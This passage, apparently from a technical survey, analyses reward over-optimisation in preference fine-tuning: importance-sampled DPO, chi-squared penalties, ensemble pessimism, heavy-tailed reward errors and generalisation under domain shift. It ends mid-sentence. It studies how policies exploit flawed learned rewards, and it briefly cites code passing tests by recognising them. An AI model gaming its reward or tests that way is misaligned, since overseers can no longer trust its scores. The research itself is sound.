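### Reweighting stored responses

A policy's own responses are expensive to generate, so Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, try to imitate online training with stored ones. They multiply the DPO loss for each pair by the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

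If the stored responses came from the reference model, $w$ is how many times more often the current policy would generate that pair than the reference model would. Averaging the weighted loss over the reference model's pairs then gives the same result as averaging the ordinary loss over the policy's own pairs, as long as the reference model can produce everything the policy can. With this weighting, the gradient of the squared penalty inside the loss again points in the same direction as the reverse KL gradient.

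Nguyen and colleagues compared the penalties' gradients in an example with four possible responses. As $\beta$ became small, the gradient of the ordinary squared penalty turned away from the KL gradient and could point the opposite way. The gradient of the weighted version stayed closely aligned with the KL gradient. The reference model gave each response a probability of at least 10% in this example, so stored data would contain plenty of each.

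The correction helps much less when a response is missing from the data. In the earlier four-response example, the only stored pair is A and B. Its weight is 0.75 under policy 1 and 0.0019 under policy 2, which gives D 95% of the time. The weighted loss still has no term for D, so it cannot lower D's probability. Once the policy rarely produces A and B, the weighting mostly stops training on them. Training also has to treat the weight as a constant, since otherwise it could reduce the loss just by making both responses unlikely.

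Very large weights would make training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them at a value $\epsilon$. (The formula as printed takes the larger of the weight and $\epsilon$, which would set a minimum, but the text describes a maximum.) The best cap in their tests was $e$, about 2.7. If D did appear in a stored pair with A, that pair would have a weight of 7.1 under policy 2, and the cap would remove more than half of it. The correction is therefore weakest for the responses that have gained the most probability.

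For long responses, the weights can also fall quickly. If the typical token probability in two 200-token responses drops from 0.50 to 0.49, the weight of the pair drops by a factor of about 3,200. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs contributed to the updates. They describe this as a form of early stopping and consider it an advantage because it needs no separate evaluation set. In their summarisation runs, the policy settled at a KL divergence of about 30.

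### Results with the weighted loss

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method, IS-DPO, on Llama-3.2-3B, using a gold reward model to judge summaries. With weak regularisation ($\beta = 0.01$), DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the training data and then declined. Adding a length penalty or a supervised loss on the preferred responses did not prevent the decline. IS-DPO kept improving or held steady, at a much lower divergence. A method with an added chi-squared penalty also avoided the decline.

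With stronger regularisation ($\beta = 0.1$), IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other methods and reached a higher win rate. Of the caps tested, 2.7 gave both the highest win rate, about 92%, and the highest divergence. In these runs, policies further from the reference model produced better summaries, so the improvement did not come from keeping the policy close to it.

They also fitted curves of win rate against the square root of KL, and concluded that IS-DPO achieves higher quality at a given divergence, which would be an improvement on early stopping. The end-of-training results cannot establish this, because at $\beta = 0.01$ the other methods had already passed their peaks, and at $\beta = 0.1$ IS-DPO had the larger divergence. Even a higher curve would not show that penalising unseen responses caused the improvement, because the weight changes the preference signal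 as well as the penalty.

The experiments on dialogue and general instructions used $\beta = 0.05$ and compared finished models. The first two results columns give win rates against the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogues, as judged by a reward model and by GPT-4.

| Method | Dialogues, reward model | Dialogues, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
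| DPO with a supervised loss | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| DPO with a chi-squared penalty | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beat DPO by about three points on the dialogues under both judges, a reward model and GPT-4, and by much less on the two general benchmarks. The length penalty ranked second under the reward model but last under GPT-4. A curve of "true" quality against divergence depends just as much on the judge, since a gold reward model is also a learned measure.

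## Whether KL divergence is a strong enough penalty

The reverse KL covers every response, but it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. Suppose the reference model gives some response one time in a million, and training raises its probability to 10% while scaling the others down equally. The reverse KL is

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}} + 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.999999} \approx 1.06$$

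in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.106 units of reward, so the change pays off if the reward model rates this response just 1.06 units above the rest.

The chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - 1$$

For the same change it is about 10,000. The table shows both divergences when a response's probability rises to 10% from different starting points.

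| Probability under the reference model | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| $10^{-50}$ | 11.2 | $10^{48}$ |

If KL is too weak in this way, extending the penalty to all responses will not be enough to prevent over-optimisation.

### How much reward a KL budget allows

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived a formula for the largest possible gain in learned reward. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, their formula implies that the best policy raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a reverse KL of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. A budget of $k$ nats therefore allows a gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2k}$, which is about 1.5 standard deviations for 1.06 nats. In this case the formula agrees exactly with the older square-root bound, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues say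 their result disproves the belief that gains grow with the square root of KL. The older bound assumes sub-Gaussian rewards, which means that extreme rewards are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer.

Without that assumption, a tiny KL divergence can allow an enormous gain in reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call the resulting failure *Catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise it. It can occur when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than exponentially.

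For example, suppose the error on a response from the reference model exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Suppose also that a policy gives responses with errors above $t$ a small share of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model.

| Error threshold $t$ | Share under the reference model | Share under the policy | Reverse KL | Gain in learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{-8}$ | 1% | 0.13 | 200 |
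| $10^8$ | $10^{-16}$ | 0.01% | 0.003 | 20,000 |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{-24}$ | 0.0001% | 0.00004 | 2,000,000 |

Further down the table, the learned reward grows without limit while the divergence approaches zero. True quality barely changes, because the policy gives the overrated responses less and less often. Changing $\beta$ makes no difference in principle, since the KL-regularised objective has no maximum at any $\beta$. The closed-form solution does not exist either, because $Z(x)$ is infinite.

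Kwa and colleagues also show that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty lets the policy reach higher and higher true quality. To find out whether reward models have heavy or light tails, they adapted a method that searches over token sequences. The results were consistent with light tails, but Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails, since heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere.

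A real model has a finite number of possible responses up to any given length, so no reward model has an infinite tail. Clipping rewards, which Song and colleagues call routine, also cuts the tail off. Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore a poor explanation for the over-optimisation that researchers have already measured. Light tails don't prevent ordinary over-optimisation, though. In the previous section, one mistaken score of 5 ruined a policy despite a full KL penalty.

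Monteiro Paes and colleagues also predict the achievable gain before training, using only the reference model's responses and their reward scores. The estimate becomes exact as the number of samples grows, but a practical sample can miss the responses that contribute most to the gain. Suppose the reference model gives one response with probability one in a million, and that response scores 5 while all others score 0. The best policy with $\beta = 0.1$ gives it practically every time. A thousand samples from the reference model have a 0.1% chance of including it, and without it the predicted gain is zero.

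### A one-line change to DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO. They start from the KL-regularised objective and add half the chi-squared divergence to the penalty. For a response whose probability ratio is $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy then satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(z + \log z) + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

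where DPO has only $\log z$. The constant cancels within a pair, as it does in DPO, which leaves the loss

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[z_w + \log z_w - z_l - \log z_l\big]\Big)$$

This derivation works only if the penalty includes the KL part. With chi-squared alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation relating reward to ratio then fails for those responses.

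The extra $z$ limits how far the best policy can raise the probability of any response. At least one response must have a ratio of 1 or less, so its $z + \log z$ is at most 1. If rewards span a range of $R$, no other response can have a $z + \log z$ more than $R/\beta$ above that, so every ratio is at most $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 10$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is 201, compared with about $10^{87}$ under KL alone. With the extra $z$, the one-in-a-million response could rise to at most 2 in 10,000.

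### Why chi-squared fits errors in the reward

Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared error of a learned reward over the reference model's responses, and let $C = 1 + \chi^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the learned reward can overrate a policy by at most $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ on average. The one-in-a-million example reaches this limit. Suppose the learned reward overrates that response by 100 units and is right about everything else. Then $\varepsilon$ is only 0.1, but the learned reward overrates the policy that gives the response 10% of the time by 10 units, which is $\sqrt{10{,}001}\times 0.1$.

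A penalty of $\beta C/2$ grows faster than $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, so the overestimate minus the penalty is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$ for any policy. No such limit holds for KL. Huang and colleagues call the $\beta C/2$ penalty pessimistic because it is large wherever the learned reward could be badly wrong.

They use it to prove that χPO's shortfall in true reward against any comparison policy $\pi^*$ is at most of the order of

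$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$ and a well-chosen $\beta$. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $V$ limits the differences between implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. Only the coverage of the comparison policy appears. In the four-response example, $C$ is 2.5 for a policy that always gives A and 100 for one that always gives D, so competing with the second takes about 40 times as many comparisons. The corresponding results for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, and those for RLHF on local coverage.

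The guarantee is more informative about how the error shrinks than about its size, since $e^{2R}$ is already about 22,000 for $R = 5$. It also requires that the data come from the reference model and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that without the Bradley-Terry assumption, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends on one policy's coverage in this way.

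### An example in which KL does worse at every weight

The case against KL also includes a worked example in which a prompt has four responses. The reference model gives a safe response, with reward 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One rare response has reward 1, and the other has reward 0, as does the fourth response.

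For a large dataset, there is about a 14% chance that no comparison includes either rare response. The data then don't show which one is good, and the learner may choose the wrong reward function. The table shows the best policies for that wrong reward when $n = 1{,}000$. Always giving the safe response would earn 0.5.

| $\beta$ | Bad rare response, KL | True reward, KL | Bad rare response, χPO | True reward, χPO |
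|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99.99% | 0.00 | 0.8% | 0.496 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.497 |
| 0.10 | 13% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.478 |
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.433 |

With KL, a small $\beta$ lets the policy shift too much probability to the bad response, while a large one keeps it too close to the reference model, which often gives the worthless fourth response. No value of $\beta$ does better than about 0.47. The KL policies in this table are exact solutions with the penalty applied to all four responses, so the problem is the form of the penalty rather than which responses it covers.

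In a two-prompt version of the example, the shortfall with KL provably shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$ for any $\beta$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for χPO. KL therefore needs exponentially more data, but the constants in the lower bound are small. For a million comparisons, the bound in the large-$\beta$ case is about 0.003 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

The same lower bound applies to DPO with an added supervised term, including the version that Cen and colleagues derived from pessimism. Their guarantee requires the set of possible reward functions to be convex, meaning that any average of two functions in the set is also in it. This is true of the linear rewards they studied, but not of neural networks in general. But the lower bound assumes that the learner picks the wrong reward function when the two tie.

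### The penalty enters through the labelled pairs

χPO does not enforce its penalty on unseen responses. It computes its loss on the dataset's pairs, as DPO does, and draws no samples from the policy. The consequences show up in the four-response example, with $\beta = 1$ and a single comparison in which A beat B. Policies 1, 2 and 3 are the ones from earlier sections.

| | A | B | C | D | DPO loss | χPO loss |
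|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.288 | 0.116 |
| Policy 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.288 | 0.275 |
| Policy 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.288 | 0.116 |
| Policy 4 | 0.03 | 0.00393 | 0.01 | 0.956 | 0.123 | 0.116 |

Unlike DPO, χPO distinguishes policy 1 from policy 2, because the term $z_w - z_l$ shrinks when both responses become unlikely. But it gives the same loss to policies 1 and 3, which differ only in the probabilities they assign to C and D. Policy 4 produces D 96% of the time and also has the same χPO loss as policy 1, because it makes B even less likely relative to A.

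The theory rules out policy 4 by assuming that, for every policy considered, the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by at most $V$, whether or not the responses appear in the data. Under policy 4, the implicit rewards of D and A differ by about 103. The published algorithm clips the difference only for labelled pairs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that checking every pair of responses may be impractical.

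Likelihood displacement weakens the new term further. When both labelled responses fall well below their reference probabilities, $z_w$ and $z_l$ are close to zero, so the loss is nearly the same as DPO's.

Another algorithm in the same paper does apply the penalty to the policy's own responses. It trains a separate reward model, then optimises the policy with reinforcement learning, subtracting a smoothed version of the probability ratio from the reward. Its guarantee does not depend on $V$, because the reward model has a fixed range. The paper's language-model experiments test only χPO.

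### Results for χPO

Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries of 512 posts with those in the dataset. The table gives average win rates over three random seeds, with standard errors.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% ± 2.1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% ± 0.8 | 56.1% ± 0.6 |
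| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% ± 0.7 | 48.0% ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% ± 3.9 | 50.6% ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% ± 1.5 | 52.8% ± 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% ± 0.2 | 51.6% ± 0.8 |

χPO is far more robust to long training and weak regularisation. It also stayed much closer to the reference model at the same $\beta$. At the standard setting in the first row, however, the two methods are level, and neither does better anywhere else in the table. A developer who can stop DPO in time therefore gains little from χPO in this experiment. χPO also declined by the fourth pass at $\beta = 0.05$, so it reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. The chi-squared penalty that Nguyen and colleagues tested was similarly robust but no clear improvement on DPO.

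Most of these runs did not use the chi-squared formula, because the ratios made training unstable. Huang and colleagues used $z^\alpha + \gamma\log z$ and searched over $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for each setting. Their final settings appear to use $\alpha = 1/4$ in every row except the second. For a response that has become 100,000 times as likely, $z$ is 100,000 but $z^{1/4}$ is only about 18. DPO had no equivalent parameters to tune, which may have favoured χPO.

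The true chi-squared penalty may be too strict for whole responses. It is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$, so at the reverse KL of 27 that the smaller HyPO model reached, it would be at least 500 billion. A policy whose ratios never exceed 201 has a reverse KL of at most 5.3. Several of the better summarisation policies in other experiments had a much larger reverse KL.

### Pessimism when nobody knows where the data came from

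χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that this is often false. The responses in UltraFeedback, for instance, came from a pool of models that included GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers cannot see. If a response was common in the data but rare under the reference model, its ratio gives the wrong idea of how well the data cover it.

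Their method, PEPO, measures uncertainty by disagreement between models instead. It works as follows.

1. Split the preference pairs into several equal subsets.
2. Train one policy on each subset with a slightly modified DPO loss. The policies share the starting model's weights, and each adds a small set of its own (a low-rank adapter).
3. For each response, take the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, after an adjustment that puts the policies on a common scale.
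4. Generate a response from one policy and accept it with a probability proportional to this lowest value divided by that policy's own probability. If it fails, draw another.

The adjustment in step 3 is necessary because DPO determines implicit rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. The adjustment divides each policy's probabilities by their typical ratio to the reference model's probabilities on responses from the other subsets. Suppose two subsets both contain the comparison between A and B, and training on them produces policies 1 and 2 from the table above. Policy 2 makes A and B much less likely than the reference model does, so the adjustment scales up all its probabilities. After scaling, the two policies agree on A and B, and policy 1 has the lower values for C and D, so the combined policy is policy 1 and D returns to 1%.

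Taking the minimum protects against drift that differs between the policies, but if both had moved to D, the combined policy would have too. This is a real possibility, since the policies start from the same model and learn from similar data.

Unlike χPO, PEPO covers unseen responses, because every response it generates has to pass the comparison between policies. It also keeps KL as its penalty. Barla and colleagues show that the combined policy is the best KL-regularised policy for the lowest reward that any member of the ensemble implies. A pessimistic reward can therefore serve the purpose for which χPO uses a stronger divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also give some theoretical support for ensembles. They prove that, under assumptions about the reward models' errors, averaging $n$ reward models brings the resulting policy's reward closer to the ideal at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

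The guarantee for PEPO depends on the coverage of a single comparison policy and doesn't require knowing who wrote the data. It applies to a tabular model, which has a separate entry for every prompt and response, so it doesn't cover how shared weights affect unseen responses. In experiments, Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and good performance for Yi-34B. The main drawback is the extra computation during generation, because each answer requires probabilities from several policies, and prompts on which they disagree need more attempts. A version that needs less computation approximates the combination of policies one token at a time.

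### When more caution makes the model worse

Stronger pessimism does not always help. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compared several methods by the highest score each reached under a held-out gold reward model. A method that optimises for the worst plausible reward function peaked at 0.79, below ordinary PPO at 1.20 and GRPO at 1.27.

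Their own method peaked at 1.43 without an explicit KL penalty. It minimises regret, the gap between the policy and the best policy for the same plausible reward function. If every response might be bad, the worst-case value is low whatever the policy does, whereas regret ignores losses that no policy could have avoided. In the version they implemented, the worst case raises the reward of a single response that the reward model rates highly but the policy seldom gives. Training therefore adds a bonus that encourages the policy to spread its probability over several highly rated responses.

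This is one benchmark, but it shows that a method can reduce over-optimisation without penalising distance from the reference model. In the exact theory, increasing the assumed uncertainty pushes the policy towards giving all responses equal probability, which for a language model would mean generating random tokens. A KL penalty pushes it back towards fluent text. Wang and colleagues still use KL to measure drift and adjust the assumed uncertainty during training.

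### Which training recipes keep the KL term

KL remains the usual penalty in RLHF, and most developers have not replaced it with a stronger divergence. Lambert observes that many other regularisers appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next. He lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the recipes based on DPO or its variants, and these recipes keep the reference model in the loss.

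The main exception is reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code with tests. Lambert lists Magistral, OpenReasonerZero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN among the recipes that removed the KL penalty. He explains that these training runs are much longer than in RLHF, and developers want the model to explore further from its starting point. He adds that the rewards are less prone to over-optimisation than a learned model of human preferences. Some recipes, including Magistral and RAGEN, also loosened the clipping that limits each update.

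The mathematics of heavy tails supports the second reason. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, no response can score above 1, and moving 1% of the policy's probability can raise the average reward by at most 0.01. A checker can still reward the wrong thing, as when a program passes the tests by recognising them instead of solving the problem. Dropping the KL term when a checker gives the reward is not evidence that preference fine-tuning can do without it, because a preference model's scores are least reliable on the unfamiliar responses that the extra exploration would reach.

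## Behaviour on responses and prompts unlike the preference data

A full-distribution penalty averages over the training prompts only, so it can protect behaviour on other prompts only through the network's shared weights.

That protection can be loose, as a small example shows. Two prompts each have two possible responses, A and B, which the reference model gives equally often. Training uses $\beta = 1$ and only the first prompt, where A's reward is $\log 3$ higher than B's. The network has a single weight $w$, which starts at zero. The log odds of A against B are $w$ on the first prompt and $3w$ on the second.

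| | $w$ | A, first prompt | A, second prompt | Reverse KL, first prompt | Reverse KL, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on the first prompt | 1.10 | 75% | 96% | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Equal penalties on both prompts | 0.11 | 53% | 58% | 0.002 | 0.014 |

The usual penalty omits the second prompt, so the divergence there is four times that on the first. Penalising both prompts prevents this but undoes almost all the learning on the first. The better outcome depends on whether A is also the better answer to the second prompt, and neither penalty contains information about that.

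### Ranking unfamiliar responses

In DPO, errors in the implicit reward on unfamiliar responses also misdirect the policy. Researchers test this reward on new pairs by counting how often it is higher for the preferred response. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, they train an explicit reward model on the same preference data.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran this comparison with Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others. On pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds of reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. The implicit reward's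 accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

When Gemma-7B was trained on the Anthropic dialogues, its implicit reward scored higher than the explicit reward on held-out dialogues (75.3% versus 71.7%) but lower on the other datasets (66.3% versus 68.3%).

Those datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time, using Gemma-2B. They changed the responses by keeping UltraFeedback's prompts and generating new answers with two versions of Llama-3-8B. They changed the prompts by training on comparisons of Reddit summaries and testing on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both tests.

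The difference also affected the finished policy. Lin and colleagues continued training Gemma-2B in rounds. In each round, the current policy answered new prompts, one of the two rewards picked the best and worst answers, and DPO trained the policy on these pairs. Ordinary DPO had reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 10.1%. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one. This fits Song and colleagues' suggestion that a separate reward model generalises better.

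In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the result depends on how the test data differ from the training data. They trained both kinds of reward using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their second training set, RewardMATH, contains solutions to mathematics problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
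|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did badly when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. On a new subject, it did about as well as the explicit reward, or better.

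The implicit reward's ten-point advantage on mathematics and code is hard to reconcile with the earlier study. Lin and colleagues also trained rewards on UltraFeedback and tested them on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models that Razin and colleagues drew on too. The implicit reward scored 72% in both studies, but the explicit reward scored 83% in Lin and colleagues' study and 21 points lower in Razin and colleagues'. The tests and base models were not identical, but a gap that large suggests that explicit reward models can also generalise poorly, depending on how developers train them.

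### Why new wording causes trouble

In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly. The explicit reward also ranked paraphrases of them perfectly, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training had moved the implicit reward for the paraphrases in the opposite direction to that for the originals.

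Their explanation starts from a single training update, with the hidden states held fixed. The explicit reward of some other response changes by

$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\,\langle h,\; h_w - h_l\rangle$$

Here $h$, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states for that response, the preferred response and the dispreferred response, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. The learning rate is $\eta$, and $g$ is positive, and larger when the reward ranks the pair wrongly. A paraphrase usually has a hidden state similar to the original's, so its reward changes in the same direction.

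The change in a response's implicit reward also depends on its wording. Making one response more likely tends to raise the probability of another where the two share a token. It often lowers that probability where they have different tokens that could plausibly follow the same text, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one. For example, an update in favour of "I agree" can make "That's right" less likely.

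For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that training never changes the difference between the implicit rewards of two unseen responses. In the four-response example, training on A and B therefore leaves the implicit reward no better than chance at ranking C against D.

For the policy, this failure is fairly harmless. C and D keep the ratio they had under the reference model, which a full-distribution penalty would also preserve. The paraphrase result is more worrying, since the policy moved towards wrong answers relative to right ones. Accuracy measures only the direction of the error, though, so the experiment does not show how often the policy would give those answers. A wider penalty could limit the movement but would not correct the ranking. It would also limit useful extrapolation like that in Example 6.1 of Song and colleagues, where training on two responses correctly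 favoured a third.

Some researchers had blamed the weakness of the implicit reward on the DPO model having to generate good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is easier to check than to solve. The implicit reward of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, but the model never generated a correct route. Even an accurate implicit reward does not guarantee good output, because making a response thousands of times more likely has no visible effect if its original probability was negligible.

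### Moving to a new domain

General benchmarks provide little evidence about whether a wider penalty helps on unfamiliar prompts. HyPO beat DPO by only 0.17 points on average across knowledge and reasoning tests, and PRO's ten-point gain on IFEval came from a version that penalised only labelled responses.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested new domains directly. They used preference data from one domain and measured performance in another, for three pairs of domains:

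- summaries of Reddit posts, then of CNN/DailyMail news articles
- answers from an engineering forum, then from a cooking forum
- responses to requests about cybercrime, then about violence and physical harm.

The experiments compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO, KTO, PPO, GRPO and ORPO, starting from the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. ORPO combines supervised training on the preferred response with a term that raises its odds relative to the dispreferred one, and uses no reference model. PPO and GRPO had a KL penalty on the policy's own responses, with a weight of 0.1. DPO, KTO and ORPO had no such penalty, although KTO uses an estimate of the KL divergence as a baseline.

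GPT-5-nano compared summaries and advice with reference answers, and OpenAI's moderation system checked the safety responses. The study's main measure is the generalisation gap, the score in the first domain minus the score in the second. To assess diversity, the study generated 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured how much they differed in meaning, following the method of *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, an earlier study of PPO by Kirk and colleagues.

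The next table gives results for Llama when both the supervised and the preference stage used only Reddit data.

| Method | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Gap | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 | 0.46 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 | 0.24 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 | 0.41 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 0.35 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 | 0.21 |

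Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO specialise too much in the training domain. They attribute the smaller gaps of GRPO and PPO to training on the policy's own responses and to the KL penalty.

The win rates on news support a weaker conclusion, because DPO, GRPO and PPO are within two points of each other. DPO's gap is large because it did much better on Reddit posts, and PPO's is negative because it ended 15 points below the supervised model on those posts. Karouzos and colleagues attribute that drop partly to PPO's instability. A developer who wanted good news summaries would have little reason to choose the methods with the full-distribution penalty. The early test by Rafailov and colleagues, which also moved from Reddit posts to CNN/DailyMail, favoured DPO by ten points.

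The ranking also changed with the training data and the model. When the supervised stage included examples from both domains, DPO had the best news win rate, at 68.5%, against 60.7% for GRPO and 58.1% for PPO. When that stage used only news, GRPO led with 63.1%, followed by PPO with 60.1% and DPO with 56.8%. When OLMo was trained only on Reddit data, the gap was −1.0 for DPO, 6.5 for PPO and 8.3 for GRPO, which reverses the pattern for Llama.

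None of these comparisons isolates the penalty. PPO and GRPO also differed from DPO in using a separate reward model and fresh responses, and for Llama their learning rate was a tenth of DPO's. Karouzos and colleagues kept the penalty weight fixed and evaluated only the final checkpoint of each run. The DPO policies may therefore have been trained past their best point, as happened with DPO in several of the over-optimisation experiments.

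On the forum questions, the gaps were mostly small, but the judge's scores may understate the damage. Engineering-trained models tended to explain roasting a turkey as a problem of heat and fat management. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to expect answers in a cook's style, the engineering-trained DPO model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

### Data from the new domain

Training data from the new domain mattered more than the choice of loss. Karouzos and colleagues used a method they call pseudo-labelling, in which a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, answered prompts from the new domain. They labelled its answers as preferred to the dataset's original ones and trained on the resulting pairs. DPO's win rate on news rose to 78.5% and GRPO's to 80.2%, while supervised training on the larger model's summaries alone reached 83.4%. Training on a tenth of the data gave similar results.

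The quality of the larger model's writing explains only part of this gain. When the larger model summarised Reddit posts instead, DPO reached 62.9% on news.

Pseudo-labelling made the output much more uniform. The diversity score fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for supervised training, DPO, KTO and ORPO. About 10% of summaries used the same stock phrases, such as the opening "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% for models trained on Reddit data. PPO and GRPO kept more variety, with scores of 0.22 and 0.25, but PPO's output was the least varied of any method when training used only Reddit data. PPO can lose variety despite its full-distribution penalty because reverse KL is weak at preserving common responses.

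The safety tests showed the clearest damage from DPO. After supervised training on the larger model's safe answers, OLMo responded safely to 99.8% of the cybercrime requests and 95.6% of those about violence. DPO training on pairs that favoured those same answers cut these rates to 74.5% and 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept both above 95%.

DPO's behaviour there resembles likelihood displacement, although Karouzos and colleagues did not measure the probabilities of the preferred answers. Neither KTO nor ORPO penalises departure from the starting model over all responses. KTO scores the likelihood of individual labelled responses instead of the difference within a pair, and ORPO scores both. Scoring individual responses may have protected the model. GRPO, which has a KL penalty, also stayed above 95%.

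### Rehearsing earlier training data

A developer can also apply a penalty to prompts outside the preference dataset. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, do this with the data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ from the supervised stage. Their method, MPO, minimises

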